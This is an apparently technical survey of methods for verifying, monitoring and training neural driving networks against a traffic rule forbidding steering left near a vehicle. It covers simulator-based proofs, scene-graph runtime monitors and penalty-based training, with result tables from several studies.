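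Several of the same researchers have since used the method for debugging and run-time checks. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) compares the concepts in a new image with those typical of correct and incorrect answers, and flags the image if its concepts are closer to those typical of incorrect answers. The check was right about 80 per cent of the time. That may help a developer sort through test images, but a monitor that was wrong about one image in five would be of little use in a car that takes ten images a second.

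### Shared blind spots

Suppose that neither h nor the driving network detects a black motorcycle at night, and the car steers left into the rider. The verifier would not return this case as a counterexample, because h outputs "no". In the two-neuron example, the early layers would give z₂ = 0 for the motorcycle, as they would for an empty lane. The monitor would not raise a warning, because zero is within the recorded limits.

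A successful proof therefore means that if the driving network ever steers left with a vehicle near, it does so only on images that h misses. This is more reassuring the less the two networks' mistakes are related. Suppose h misses 2.5 per cent of near vehicles, as in the invented sample, and an engineer worries that the driving network steers left beside dark motorcycles. If the two networks' mistakes are unrelated, h would recognise almost all of these motorcycles, so the verifier would find a counterexample if the fault existed. A successful proof is then strong evidence that it does not. If h reads the driving network's own late layer, however, it may well miss the same motorcycles, and the proof could succeed even if the fault exists.

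Mangal and colleagues give two examples of such a repeated error. In the first, their network mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP classified the image correctly from the pixels, but from the network's late-layer values it also classified it as a ship. The same happened with a ship that the network mistook for a frog. These are only two selected images, but in both, a separate recogniser would have caught an error that a recogniser on a late layer repeated.

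Using this comparison, Hu and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent of their network's misclassifications arose in the layers that extract features from the image, and about 60 per cent in the final layer, which turns the features into an answer. A recogniser on the late layer can still output "yes" when only the final layer is wrong, so the verifier can find the fault, but the recogniser will probably be wrong too if the features are wrong. When the researchers made small changes to images to fool the network, about 90 per cent of the resulting errors were in the features. These figures come from photographs of single objects, so the proportions for a driving network could be quite different.

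To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train the specification and driving networks on different data, and they prefer different designs too. This should help, but both datasets may still contain few motorcycles at night. Both networks also receive the same image. If a motorcycle is too dark for the camera to register, or outside its field of view, no recogniser that uses this image can detect it. Testing against lidar-based labels would at least reveal such misses, and γ would then include them.

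*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), a research agenda that Neider co-wrote, gives specification networks a modest role. It cites the approach as "one mechanism" for stating properties that combine networks with logic. It proposes concentrating proofs on parts of a system whose correctness engineers can specify and check independently, and using foundation models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles". A vision-language model that decided alone whether a vehicle is near would be a trusted oracle in this sense.

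The agenda also recommends that perception components report "unknown" when they are too uncertain. For the 5-metre rule, h could have this third answer, and the formula could treat it like "yes":

for every image x: h(x) ≠ no → N(x) ≤ 0

Suppose that h now outputs "unknown" for 15 of the 20 vehicles it missed in the invented sample, and for 500 images that show no near vehicle. Then γ falls from 0.2 to 0.05 per cent, but the number of images with no near vehicle on which the driving network must not steer left rises from 300 to 800. h still misses the other five vehicles because it outputs "no near vehicle" with high confidence, and the driving network may miss them too.

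## Using a simulator or image generator to define the inputs

A driving simulator does the reverse of a recogniser, which takes an image and works out whether a vehicle is near. An engineer places a car 4 metres to the left, and the simulator draws the image that a camera would record. The car's position is already known, so nobody has to work it out from the image.

Let s be a *scene description*, a list of numbers such as the gap d to the nearest vehicle on the left, the brightness of its paint and the height of the sun. Let g, which stood for a gap in the earlier proofs, now be the program that turns s into an image x = g(s). The 5-metre rule becomes:

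for every scene description s with d ≤ 5: N(g(s)) ≤ 0

The precondition is again an inequality on a single number, which avoids the circularity argument. The verifier treats the simulator or image generator g and the driving network N as one function from the scene parameters s to the steering angle.

A toy camera with one pixel shows how this works. The road has brightness 0.5. The neighbouring car's paint has brightness c, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the car affects the pixel more the closer it is:

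x = 0.5 + (c − 0.5)(1 − d/10), for d from 0 to 10 metres

The network steers left by 0.02 radians on an empty road, and less far left, then right, as the pixel departs from the colour of the road:

N(x) = 0.02 − 0.1·|x − 0.5|

If the scene descriptions include only black and white cars, the rule holds. When d is at most 5, the pixel differs from 0.5 by at least 0.25, so the steering angle is at most −0.005. If the descriptions include every shade of paint, the verifier can return the counterexample d = 2 and c = 0.5. This is a grey car on a grey road, and the network steers left by 0.02 radians. An engineer can understand this counterexample without looking at the image.

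A recogniser that read the same pixel would also miss the grey car, and a proof based on it would not cover that case. Here the rule still applies, because the precondition depends on s, not the image. The rule also applies to a car directly alongside that a front camera cannot record. The camera's image is then identical to one of an empty road, and if the network steers left on that image, the verifier will find the violation.

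### CAMUS

Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed this change of variable in 2019. The name CAMUS stands for "Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators". For a network f and a set S of scene descriptions, their general formula is:

for every s in S: Φ(s, f(g(s)))

The property to prove, Φ, can refer to s as well as to the network's output, so it can compare the steering with the vehicles' actual positions. This replaces both question marks in the formula for ordinary images.

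They recommend splitting the network into a perception part p and a reasoning part r. The perception part has to recover the scene description from the image to within a tolerance ε:

for every s in S: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

The perception part, p, may ignore irrelevant details such as decoration. For the 5-metre rule, it would only have to recover d. The parts p and r correspond to the perception and controller contracts, but a verifier can now also try to prove the perception contract for simulated images. An engineer could prove p once and repeat only the easier proof for r when the traffic rules change. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept that this split goes against the trend towards end-to-end networks, but compare it to the coding standards for critical software, which forbid some convenient constructions to make programs safer.

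Their toy driving case uses square grids of black and white pixels, in which each white pixel is an obstacle. The simulator is a short Python script that takes the number and positions of the obstacles. If any obstacle is in the bottom half of the image, the "danger zone", the network must output "change direction". It has two hidden layers, with half and a quarter as many neurons as the image has pixels. In the version published in 2020, Girard-Satabin and colleagues used general-purpose constraint solvers to prove that the network never misses an obstacle:

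| Image size | Possible images | Training images | Time with z3 | Time with CVC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 461 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
| 5 × 5 | 2,672 | 500 | 30 s | 61 s |
| 7 × 7 | 19,650 | 500 | 434 s | No answer in an hour |

Two other solvers proved nothing at any size. A network that always outputs "change direction" would also satisfy this property, so a second property rules out false alarms.

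The experiment did not test the hardest part of the proposal, because the formula did not include the simulator. The simulator's images contain only black and white pixels, so the team replaced the simulator with the constraint that every pixel is 0 or 1. They wrote the precondition directly over pixels, as "at least one pixel in the danger zone is white", which they acknowledge is possible only because the problem is so simple. The constraint also allows images that the simulator doesn't draw. Of the roughly 560 trillion black and white images of 7 × 7 pixels, only 19,650 have at most three obstacles.

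With a realistic simulator, someone would have to express its whole drawing procedure as constraints detailed enough for a solver to use. Girard-Satabin and colleagues left that to future work.

### Generate and Verify

Other researchers train a neural network to imitate the simulator. Verifiers already accept neural networks, so they can analyse this generator and the network under test together. *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) did this for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking.

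The scene description has two numbers, the distance to the line and the angle between the car and the line. 10,000 images were recorded in the simulator AirSim, cropped, converted to black and white and shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. The generator has two layers of 64 neurons and a final layer that produces the image. The distance network averages blocks of pixels, then passes the averages through one layer of 64 neurons. The property required this network's estimate to always be within 0.25 metres of the true distance.

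Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and checked each one separately. For a second experiment, they took half of the training images and cut a gap of varying width into the line in each. They left the gap out of the scene description and let the generator learn an extra input for it. They also used a different distance network and allowed an error of 0.5 metres.

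| | Intact line | Broken line |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 400 | 242 |
| Proved | 218 (55%) | 89 (37%) |
| Counterexample found | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| Undecided | 126 (32%) | 65 (27%) |

The first experiment took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. The counterexamples formed a pattern, with some close to the line at one set of angles and others about 3 metres away at the opposite angles. An engineer could use these counterexamples to decide which training images to add.

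For the 5-metre rule, the equivalent property would limit the error in the distance to the neighbouring vehicle. Describing that scene takes more than two numbers. Suppose an engineer adds the vehicle's paint and position along the road, the height of the sun and the density of the fog, and divides each of the six ranges into 20 parts. This makes 64 million cells, which would take more than 3,000 years to verify at the same rate. Verifiers have become much faster since 2020, but each added quantity still multiplies the number of cells.

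Serrano and colleagues call their result correctness "modulo" the generator. They trained the generator and the distance network on the same images. If those images leave something out, such as a line half covered by snow, the distance network has not learned to read it, and the proof will not reveal the problem because the generator has not learned to draw it either.

### How a latent region comes to mean "right turn"

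Parameshwaran and Wang wanted to verify steering networks without listing the contents of the scene. They recorded images in CARLA while the simulator's autopilot drove around a track, and reduced them to 80 × 64 greyscale pixels. They then trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The training gives similar images similar codes. Each code has eight numbers, and the set of possible codes is the *latent space*.

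None of the eight numbers has a meaning that anyone chose in advance. A region of the latent space gets the meaning "right turn" in four steps:

1. Collect the images whose steering command is to the right.
2. Compute their codes, and keep those within two standard deviations of the average.
3. Take the smallest convex shape that contains these codes.
4. Enlarge the shape slightly to allow for variation.

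The verifier then checks that the steering network steers right on every image reconstructed from a code in the region. The team tested two networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, on five properties. Two of the properties concerned only steering direction, and the other three required the steering value to stay within a range, such as −0.1 to 0.1. α,β-CROWN proved all five for both networks, in less than a second each.

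Parameshwaran and Wang also trained autoencoders on images with altered brightness or motion blur. Of 50 checks using these autoencoders, 45 succeeded. In one failure, which resembles a violation of the 5-metre rule, the verifier did not confirm that ResNet18 never steers left in the "right turn" region when brightness varied from 50 to 150 per cent of normal. Two of the brightness checks took 3 to 5 seconds when run directly on pixels, compared with about half a second when run on codes.

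The source of the label is unclear. Parameshwaran and Wang describe the data using the steering command recorded during the simulated drive, but their formal definition of the region uses the output of the network under test. Under that definition, the property requires only that the network steer right on images similar to those on which it already steers right, so a network that steers right into an obstacle can pass. A network that always steers left would have no "right turn" region to check. If the labels are the autopilot's recorded commands, the property compares the network with an independent driver, although the autopilot could also be wrong.

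### Giving a region the meaning "vehicle within 5 metres on the left"

For the 5-metre rule, the label has to be the distance to the vehicle, which the simulator or lidar can supply. The recordings would need many kinds of vehicle at many distances, including some just beyond 5 metres. Any image processing would also have to leave the vehicles visible. Parameshwaran and Wang processed their images to retain only the lane markings, which works for a road without traffic but could erase a neighbouring car.

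The codes must also preserve the distance. An autoencoder learns to reproduce most of the image well, but a dark motorcycle occupies few pixels, so omitting it may add little to the reconstruction error. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem with Audi's network, where they could not find information about traffic in adjacent lanes in the late layers. An engineer can test whether the distance is preserved by trying to predict the lidar distance from the code. If the prediction is poor, no region of the latent space can correspond to "within 5 metres".

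The shape of the region causes two further errors. First, a convex shape that contains the codes for a black car and a white car also contains every code on the line between them, and a code halfway along may produce a faint grey smear or an empty road. The rule would then forbid steering left on an empty road. Second, the cut at two standard deviations removes unusual images, which are the ones that most need checking. If each of the eight numbers independently followed a bell curve, and the cut applied to each, about 31 per cent of the codes would fall outside, though the enlarged shape may recover some of these.

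A simpler method, which Serrano and colleagues used, is to make the distance d an input of the generator and use learned numbers only for the rest of the image. The region is then d ≤ 5 metres, and the engineer doesn't have to fit a shape to it. If the distance labels are wrong by up to 0.1 metres, she can prove the rule for d ≤ 5.1. She still has to check that the generated images show the vehicle at the input distance, for example by measuring the gap in a sample of them.

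### Proofs about braking

Researchers have since used image generators to prove properties of whole drives, mostly in braking tasks. The generator replaces the camera, and the verifier computes which positions and speeds the car can reach after each control cycle. Such a proof is closer to a guarantee against collisions than a proof about single images is, but none of these studies involves steering beside another vehicle.

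*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a car approaching a stopped vehicle in the CARLA simulator. The car must not hit the vehicle, and after two seconds it must be within 3.5 metres of it. Earlier image generators also took random numbers as input, to make their images more varied. Geng and colleagues object that these numbers have no physical meaning, so an engineer has no basis for limiting them and has to choose wide ranges. The verifier must then cover images that the camera never produces.

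Their own generator, a *deterministic world model*, has no random inputs and draws exactly one image for each distance and speed. They compared it with a generator of the earlier type on the same sets of starting positions. The verifier's lower and upper bounds on the satisfaction margin averaged 1.83 metres apart with the earlier generator and 0.48 metres apart with the new one.

They also trained the generator to make the braking network respond as it does to the simulator's own images. On a braking scale from 0 to 1, the two responses differed by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.123 for the earlier generator. When the team gave this goal 1,000 times as much weight, the image error nearly tripled while the braking error hardly changed. They note that such a generator fits the given controller rather than the camera, so it may not be suitable for checking a different controller.

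A generator that draws one image per position cannot show both a black car and a white car at the same position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores this variation with inputs that represent physical quantities, such as lighting. An engineer can give each quantity a range, and the proof covers every combination within those ranges. For the 5-metre rule, paint brightness could be one of these inputs.

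One study tested emergency braking in front of a stationary obstacle, using 32 × 32 pixel images. It divided the ranges of distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. An earlier team had left more than a third of the cells undecided in the greyscale version and had no results for the colour version.

| Generator | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
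|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, greyscale | Earlier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Earlier, greyscale | New | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New, colour | New | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new method had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells in the last row. In the greyscale version, working backwards from a collision to the states that could lead to it settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells, including all 2,669 that the earlier method had already proved. Of the cells the earlier method had left undecided, working forwards settled 2,208 and working backwards settled 1,105.

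No controller could prevent most of the crashes, so the total overstates how many are due to the network. In the model, the car can slow down by at most 7.9 metres per second squared, and in about 32 per cent of the starting range it is already too close to stop even with full braking.

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's distance network with a simpler one that is easier to verify. Its average error was 0.38 metres, more than twice that of a large network of the original type. If an engineer allows half a metre of error for the 5-metre rule, the average error uses up most of it. The proof therefore applies to a car with less accurate distance estimates than the original.

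### Generated images and real cameras

A proof of this kind covers only the images the generator can produce. Whether it applies to a real car depends on how closely those images match the ones from the car's camera. The researchers measure this match but do not prove it. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

Structural similarity is a common measure of how alike two images are, and it equals 1 when they are identical. On images not seen in training, Akinwande and colleagues' generator scored 0.82 in colour and 0.71 in greyscale, while the earlier generators scored 0.49 and 0.45. Their complete proof for greyscale images covers the less faithful of the two greyscale generators. Serrano and colleagues also measured 0.82, but on much simpler black and white images.

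All these scores compare generated images with simulated ones. None of these studies measures the additional difference between the simulator and a real road. Average scores can also hide the errors that matter. A generator that reproduces the road and sky perfectly but leaves out a motorcycle can still get a high score.

An engineer can allow for some error in the generated images by proving a stronger property than the rule requires. In the one-pixel example with black and white cars, the steering angle is never above −0.005 when a car is near. The network's output changes by a tenth of any change in the pixel, so the rule still holds if the real pixel differs from the generated one by up to 0.05. But the proof covers only images that g generates, and g does not generate fog. If fog halves the contrast of a black car 5 metres away, the pixel changes by 0.125 and the network steers left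 by 0.0075 radians.

Parameshwaran and Wang rely on a limit of this kind. They assume that the steering network's output for a reconstructed image is close to its output for the original, and aim for a difference of about 1 per cent. An engineer could test such an assumption by driving a car with lidar, generating an image for each measured scene and comparing the network's steering for the real and generated images. This would show how often the limit fails on similar roads, but it cannot prove that the limit always holds.

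Girard-Satabin and colleagues require simulated images to be both realistic and varied enough to cover the situations the network must handle. If the scene descriptions include cars and lorries but no electric scooters, the proof of the 5-metre rule does not cover scooters, even if the images are realistic.

A more powerful generator would help with both problems but would be harder to verify. The earlier colour generator in the braking study had 3.86 million parameters, and the resulting verification problem did not fit in the memory of an NVIDIA H100 data-centre processor. Akinwande and colleagues' replacement has 29,000 parameters. A generator that draws detailed street scenes needs far more, so for now engineers can use one to test a driving network on chosen scenes but not to prove that the network satisfies a property.

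A proof applies to the road only if the generator is accurate enough for every scene in the set. A counterexample requires accuracy in only one scene, which an engineer can recreate and test. For example, if the verifier finds that the network steers left with a grey car 2 metres away on the left, an engineer can park a grey car in that position beside a real camera and check whether the network still steers left.

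## Checking and training with descriptions of the scene

A simulator draws its images from the position of every vehicle. Engineers can also use these positions to check whether a car follows the 5-metre rule throughout a simulated drive, and to train a network to follow it. Both methods work on networks of any size because they don't need a verifier, but they don't prove that the network will always follow the rule.

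Toledo (2025), in *SD4AS*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Virginia, bases both methods on the *scene graph*, a description of a traffic scene as objects joined by relations. Each object has a type, such as "car" or "lane", and may have attributes, such as a speed or the colour of a traffic light. If a car is 4 metres away in the next lane to the left, the graph might contain these relations:

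| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | is in | lane 2 |
| Car 1 | is in | lane 1 |
| Lane 2 | has on its left | lane 1 |
| Ego vehicle | has on its left | car 1 |
| Ego vehicle | is within 5 metres of | car 1 |

A list of vehicles and their positions would be enough to check the 5-metre rule, so most of this information isn't needed for it. To check a rule about red lights, the software also has to know which light controls which lane. One graph can be used for all such rules, whereas the recogniser h checked each image for only one condition.

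### The 5-metre rule as a query

Toledo's query language has a few basic operations. In the lines below, `relSet` collects every object that a given relation joins to the ego vehicle, `filterByAttr` keeps the objects with a given attribute, and the vertical bars count the members of a set:

```
near      = relSet(Ego, within5m)
left      = relSet(Ego, toLeftOf)
vehicles  = filterByAttr(near ∩ left, kind, x is a vehicle)
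steerLeft = filterByAttr(Ego, steer, x > 0)

isVehicleNearLeft:  |vehicles| > 0
isSteerLeft:        |steerLeft| = 1
```

The last two lines are either true or false at each moment, so the rule is an ordinary temporal-logic formula:

G( isVehicleNearLeft → not isSteerLeft )

Toledo's own software treats steering to the right as positive, so an engineer using it would have to write x < 0 in the fourth line. The standard distance relations come from an earlier tool and have boundaries at 4, 7 and 10 metres. Unless the engineer adds a relation for 5 metres, the rule has to use 4 or 7 metres instead.

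In the CARLA simulator, Toledo's program reads the positions directly from the simulation, so the graph is accurate and includes vehicles outside every camera's view, such as a car directly alongside. On a real road, other software has to build the graph from sensor data, and the check leaves out any vehicle that this software fails to detect.

### How the monitor runs

To check a formula during a drive, the software converts it into a *state machine*, a program that is always in one of a few states and moves between them based on the latest measurements. The 5-metre rule needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violated". The machine moves to "violated" if the car steers left while a vehicle is near on the left, and it stays there.

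Rules about time need more states. Under the response rule, a gap of 5 metres or less must grow to more than 5 metres within two seconds. If the monitor runs twice a second, five consecutive checks span two seconds, so the car breaks the rule when the gap is too small in all five. The machine has to count consecutive checks where the gap is too small, so it needs one state for each count from zero to four and a sixth for "violated".

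Toledo's rule for stop signs needs a state machine with four states. When a stop sign or stop line begins to control the car's lane, the machine enters a waiting state. If the car stops, the machine returns to its normal state. If the car has not stopped by the time the sign or line no longer controls the lane, the machine records a violation. The rule is weaker than the law, because a car could satisfy it by stopping well before the line and then driving across, or by stopping once for two successive signs.

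In each cycle, the monitor builds the graph, adds the car's speed and chosen steering, evaluates the queries and updates the state machines. This took 355 milliseconds on average in Toledo's experiments, mostly to build the graph, so the monitor ran twice a second. Toledo considers that fast enough for manoeuvres that last several seconds, such as crossing a junction.

The check is slow for the 5-metre rule. Suppose the ego vehicle begins to move left at 1 metre per second just after a check. The next check starts half a second later and takes 0.36 seconds. By then the car has crossed 0.86 metres of the 1.7-metre gap between cars centred in adjacent lanes. A brief swerve could also begin and end between two checks.

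### Nine rules and three driving systems

Toledo's group tested the monitors on Interfuser, TCP and LAV, three research systems that led a public CARLA driving competition in June 2022. TCP uses one camera, and the other two use three cameras and a lidar. Each system drove ten routes in a simulated town while the monitors checked nine rules based on Virginia's traffic code. The team tried three thresholds for each of three rules, making 15 monitors in all. The table shows on how many routes each system broke each rule.

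| Rule | Interfuser | TCP | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not enter the opposing lane | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Do not leave the road | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do not steer right in the rightmost lane, except in a junction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not exceed 5, 10 or 15 m/s within 4 metres of a vehicle ahead | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Do not use the throttle after coming within 4 metres of a vehicle ahead | 3 | 2 | 3 |
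| Do not stop without a reason | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Do not occupy several lanes for more than 5, 10 or 15 seconds | 10, 5, 5 | 5, 3, 3 | 8, 6, 5 |
| Leave a junction within 5, 10 or 15 seconds | 10, 5, 5 | 8, 0, 0 | 10, 6, 1 |
| Stop at stop signs | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Every system broke the rule against steering right on every route. The most likely explanation is that the rule is too literal, though this is an interpretation and not a finding of the study. The monitor counts any steering value above zero as steering right, so even following a right-hand bend or making a tiny correction violates the rule. The 5-metre rule has the same problem if its postcondition is δ ≤ 0.

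One of Interfuser's other violations shows why a car should sometimes break this rule. On a right-hand bend, Interfuser did not steer far enough to the right and drifted into the opposing lane. On a two-lane road, a car that obeyed the rule against steering right would cross the centre line even sooner.

The monitors also stop counting after the first violation on a route, so a system that made one small correction gets the same result as one that repeatedly swerved off the road. The satisfaction margin could distinguish the two if the engineer chose sensible units.

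### False alarms from a 7-metre threshold

The rule against stopping without a reason shows how a threshold can cause false alarms. It forbids a moving car to stop if no vehicle is within 7 metres ahead in its lane and no red light or stop sign applies. The three systems broke this rule on 17 routes in total, and the team examined each case:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The car stopped without justification | 9 |
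| The car stopped for a stationary vehicle more than 7 metres ahead | 4 |
| A traffic light was changing from red | 4 |

Almost half of the alarms were therefore false. An engineer could remove some of them by raising the threshold to 15 metres, but the monitor would then not flag an unnecessary stop when another vehicle was 12 metres ahead. The rule's 7-metre threshold comes from the earlier tool's relations, not from Virginia law.

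Whether a car violates a rule also depends on how the graph defines the road. LAV's only violation for leaving the road occurred when it turned left too sharply and drove into the space between two lanes. The car was still on pavement, but the graph labels any place outside a marked traffic lane as off the road.

### Keeping track of the same vehicle

Toledo also examined how much of the traffic code such formulas can express. Of 207 numbered sections, 114 apply to automated cars. The others cover matters such as administration or how many hours a person may drive in a day. The query language and temporal logic can fully express 87 of the 114 sections and part of another eight. Four of the remaining 19 are too vague to formalize, such as the ban on "reckless driving". The other 15 require tracking a particular vehicle over time, which these formulas cannot express.

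*Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) explains the difficulty with the rule against following too closely. If the ego vehicle is too close to a van, changes lanes, and is then too close to a different car, the statement "the ego vehicle is too close to a vehicle" is true at both moments. A monitor that checks only this statement therefore reports that the ego vehicle has been following a vehicle, even though it has followed neither the van nor the car.

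The paper's solution is a language with variables that can refer to the same object at different moments. A formula can assign the variable e to the van and then test whether the ego vehicle is still too close to e at the next step. With these variables, the language can express 110 of the 114 sections.

The basic 5-metre rule does not need such a variable, because it forbids steering left regardless of which vehicle is near, but the response rule might. Suppose two cars overtake on the left, each within 5 metres for 1.2 seconds, and the second arrives just before the first leaves. The distance to the nearest vehicle then stays at 5 metres or less for more than two seconds, so the original formula is violated, while a formula that tracks each car separately is not. The engineer has to decide whether the rule concerns one vehicle staying near or any vehicle occupying the space beside the car.

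*Scene Flow Specifications* also tested three research driving systems. In 30 test drives, the systems broke rules of this kind more than 40 times, and 34 of these violations were failures to yield properly at intersections. The method depends on the graph giving each vehicle the same identity throughout. If the tracking software gives a neighbouring car a new identity after a second, the monitor restarts its two-second count and may miss the violation.

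### Finding gaps in the data

Scene graphs can also show whether a dataset contains the situations that a rule is about. Toledo's coverage method puts two images in the same group if their graphs have the same objects and relations. It sorted 46,006 simulated images into 9,532 groups. The largest group, which showed an empty single-lane road, contained a quarter of the images. About two-thirds of the groups contained only one image.

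The situation closest to the 5-metre rule's precondition was a car in the nearest lane to the left. Toledo divided the distance to such a car into five bands, from "near collision" to "visible". Each band may or may not contain a car, which gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, or 31 without the one in which the lane is empty. The dataset contained 26 of the 31 arrangements, but the four simulated towns contributed very differently:

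| Town | Arrangements present, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Town 1 | 0 |
| Town 2 | 0 |
| Town 4 | 24 |
| Town 10 | 23 |
| All four together | 26 |

Towns 1 and 2 have no lane to the left for traffic in the same direction, so an engineer who used only data from these towns could not test or train a network for cars overtaking on the left. Oncoming cars do pass on the left there, and the 5-metre rule as written covers them too, so the engineer would have to decide whether to count them.

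An arrangement counts as present in these figures if at least one image shows it, so the figures do not measure the share of images that show a car on the left.

No town had any examples of an empty left lane with a vehicle close ahead, which is when a driver might want to overtake. Toledo attributes this gap partly to CARLA's built-in driver, which avoids getting close to other vehicles. Careful driving can therefore produce a dataset with few examples of the situations where a safety rule matters most.

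Toledo's group then compared coverage with the errors of a steering network. They trained it on about 80 per cent of the images and counted an error of more than 5 degrees as a failure. After excluding types of scene in which the network had already failed during training, they were left with 263 failures on the test images. Of these, 101 (38 per cent) occurred in types of scene absent from the training data. More varied data might have prevented some failures, but the other 162 occurred in types of scene that were in the training data.

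### Training a network to follow the rule

Ordinary training teaches a driving network to imitate recorded steering and acceleration. *T4PC*, by Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, adds a penalty for breaking rules. The Vehicle language can also turn a rule into a training penalty, but its preconditions concern the network's numerical inputs. T4PC takes the precondition from a scene graph, so it works for a network that reads images.

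For the 5-metre rule, the method would have four steps:

1. The software builds a scene graph for each training image and labels the image according to whether a vehicle is within 5 metres on the left.
2. It checks whether the recorded driver obeyed the rule. If not, training ignores the recorded action for that image, so the network doesn't learn to copy the mistake.
3. If a vehicle is near and the network steers too far left, the software adds a penalty equal to the distance from the nearest permitted steering value.
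4. After each pass through the data, the software increases the rule's weight in proportion to the total penalty.

The network's steering output runs from −1 to 1, and the team's steering rules allow a tolerance of 0.07. With the sign convention used for δ, the penalty for the 5-metre rule would be:

penalty = max(0, steering − 0.07) if a vehicle is near on the left, and 0 otherwise

If the network outputs 0.10 with a vehicle near, the penalty is 0.03. Training minimises the imitation error plus λ times the penalty. The weight λ starts at zero, and in the team's main experiments it rose after each pass by 0.1 times the total penalty, so a total of 30 would raise it by 3. A rule that the network keeps breaking therefore carries more weight as training continues.

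The tolerance avoids penalising tiny corrections, but it is wide. An output of 1 means 70 degrees, so the tolerance of 0.07 means 4.9 degrees. At that angle, a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase turns in a circle with a radius of about 33 metres. At 10 metres per second on a straight road, it would cross a 1.7-metre gap in about one second without penalty. An engineer training for the 5-metre rule would need a narrower tolerance that accounts for the road's curvature, or a network that outputs sideways speed.

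The software also checks the rules for contradictions. If the preconditions of two rules are true for the same training image, some action must satisfy both postconditions. For example, a rule that requires steering away from a vehicle on the left conflicts with a rule that requires steering away from a vehicle on the right if any image in the data shows vehicles on both sides. The developer then has to revise the rules. If the data contain no such image, the check doesn't find the conflict. Toledo and colleagues accept this limitation because training uses only the situations in the dataset.

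The dataset also needs enough images that each rule applies to. If there are too few, the software can create more by altering existing data. For a stop-sign rule, the team changed the recorded speed and left the image unchanged. For the 5-metre rule, an engineer would have to insert a vehicle into the image and sometimes also change the recorded steering.

The simulator labels an image "near" even when the nearby car is hidden from the front camera. Training would then penalise the network for steering left on what looks like an empty road, and the network could reduce this penalty only by steering left less often in general. An engineer could remove such examples from training, but another part of the vehicle would then have to prevent a collision with the hidden car.

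### What the training achieved

Toledo and colleagues first trained a network that turned one camera image into steering and acceleration. They used about 400,000 images from six simulated towns and tested each network on a town that they had left out of its training. They report a 67 per cent improvement in conformance over the same network trained without penalties. The results for individual rules varied widely:

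| Rule | Violations without penalties | Trained on this rule alone | Trained on all six rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if something is within 10 metres ahead in the lane | 522 | 192 | 423 |
| Stop for a red or yellow light | 4,198 | 854 | 1,118 |
| Accelerate if there is no reason to stop | 2,293 | 1,511 | 1,781 |
| Accelerate at a green light if the lane ahead is clear | 588 | 190 | 471 |
| Do not steer right in the rightmost lane | 5,912 | 0 | 0 |
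| Do not steer left in the leftmost lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule has almost the same postcondition as the 5-metre rule, but the original network never broke it, so the experiment could not show whether the penalty helps with steering left. The first rule's precondition, like that of the 5-metre rule, depends on the distance to another object. Its violations fell by 63 per cent when the team trained on it alone, but by only 19 per cent when they trained on all six rules. The team attributes the generally smaller improvements from joint training to competition between the rules, some of which call for acceleration and others for braking.

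They also think networks learn a rule more easily when its precondition is easy to see. A traffic light's colour is visible in the image, but a single camera gives only indirect evidence of whether something is within 10 metres. The 5-metre rule depends on a distance too, so it may be one of the harder rules to learn.

In a second experiment, the team gave TCP and Interfuser some further training and let them drive in the simulator. For each system, the baseline was a copy with the same amount of further training but no penalties. TCP's training targeted stop signs, and these were its average infraction scores:

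| Further training, as a share of the original | Without penalties | With penalties | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.54 | 45% |
| 15% | 1.02 | 0.59 | 42% |
| 20% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 28% |

The 38 per cent reduction in TCP's stop-sign infractions is the average of these three results, although the paper's introduction describes the reduction in targeted infractions as "up to 38%". Interfuser's red-light infractions fell by more than half, from 0.42 to 0.19, after the longest training.

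Some improvements came with worse results on other measures. After the shortest training, TCP got stuck more often than its baseline. After the longest training, Interfuser's score for running out of time on a route rose from 0.14 to 0.23. A similar problem could arise with the 5-metre rule, because a network can avoid every violation by never steering left. Engineers therefore have to check that the car still changes lanes and follows left-hand bends when it should.

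Neither the 67 per cent nor the 38 per cent figure is a proof that the rule holds. The penalty makes violations less likely on images like those in the training data. The tests count violations on a limited number of other images or drives, so even a count of zero would not rule out violations on untested images. The scene-graph labels do not give a verifier the precondition it would need, because they exist only for recorded images.

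### Graphs from real images

Outside a simulator, the quality of a scene graph depends on perception. Toledo's group checked an existing program called RoadScene2Vec, with its default settings, by comparing its graphs of 15 real images with what one of the researchers saw:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 9 |
| One error | 1 |
| Several errors | 5 |

Nine out of 15 is 60 per cent, but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths. The check also counted errors of every kind, so it does not show how often the program would miss a nearby vehicle on the left.

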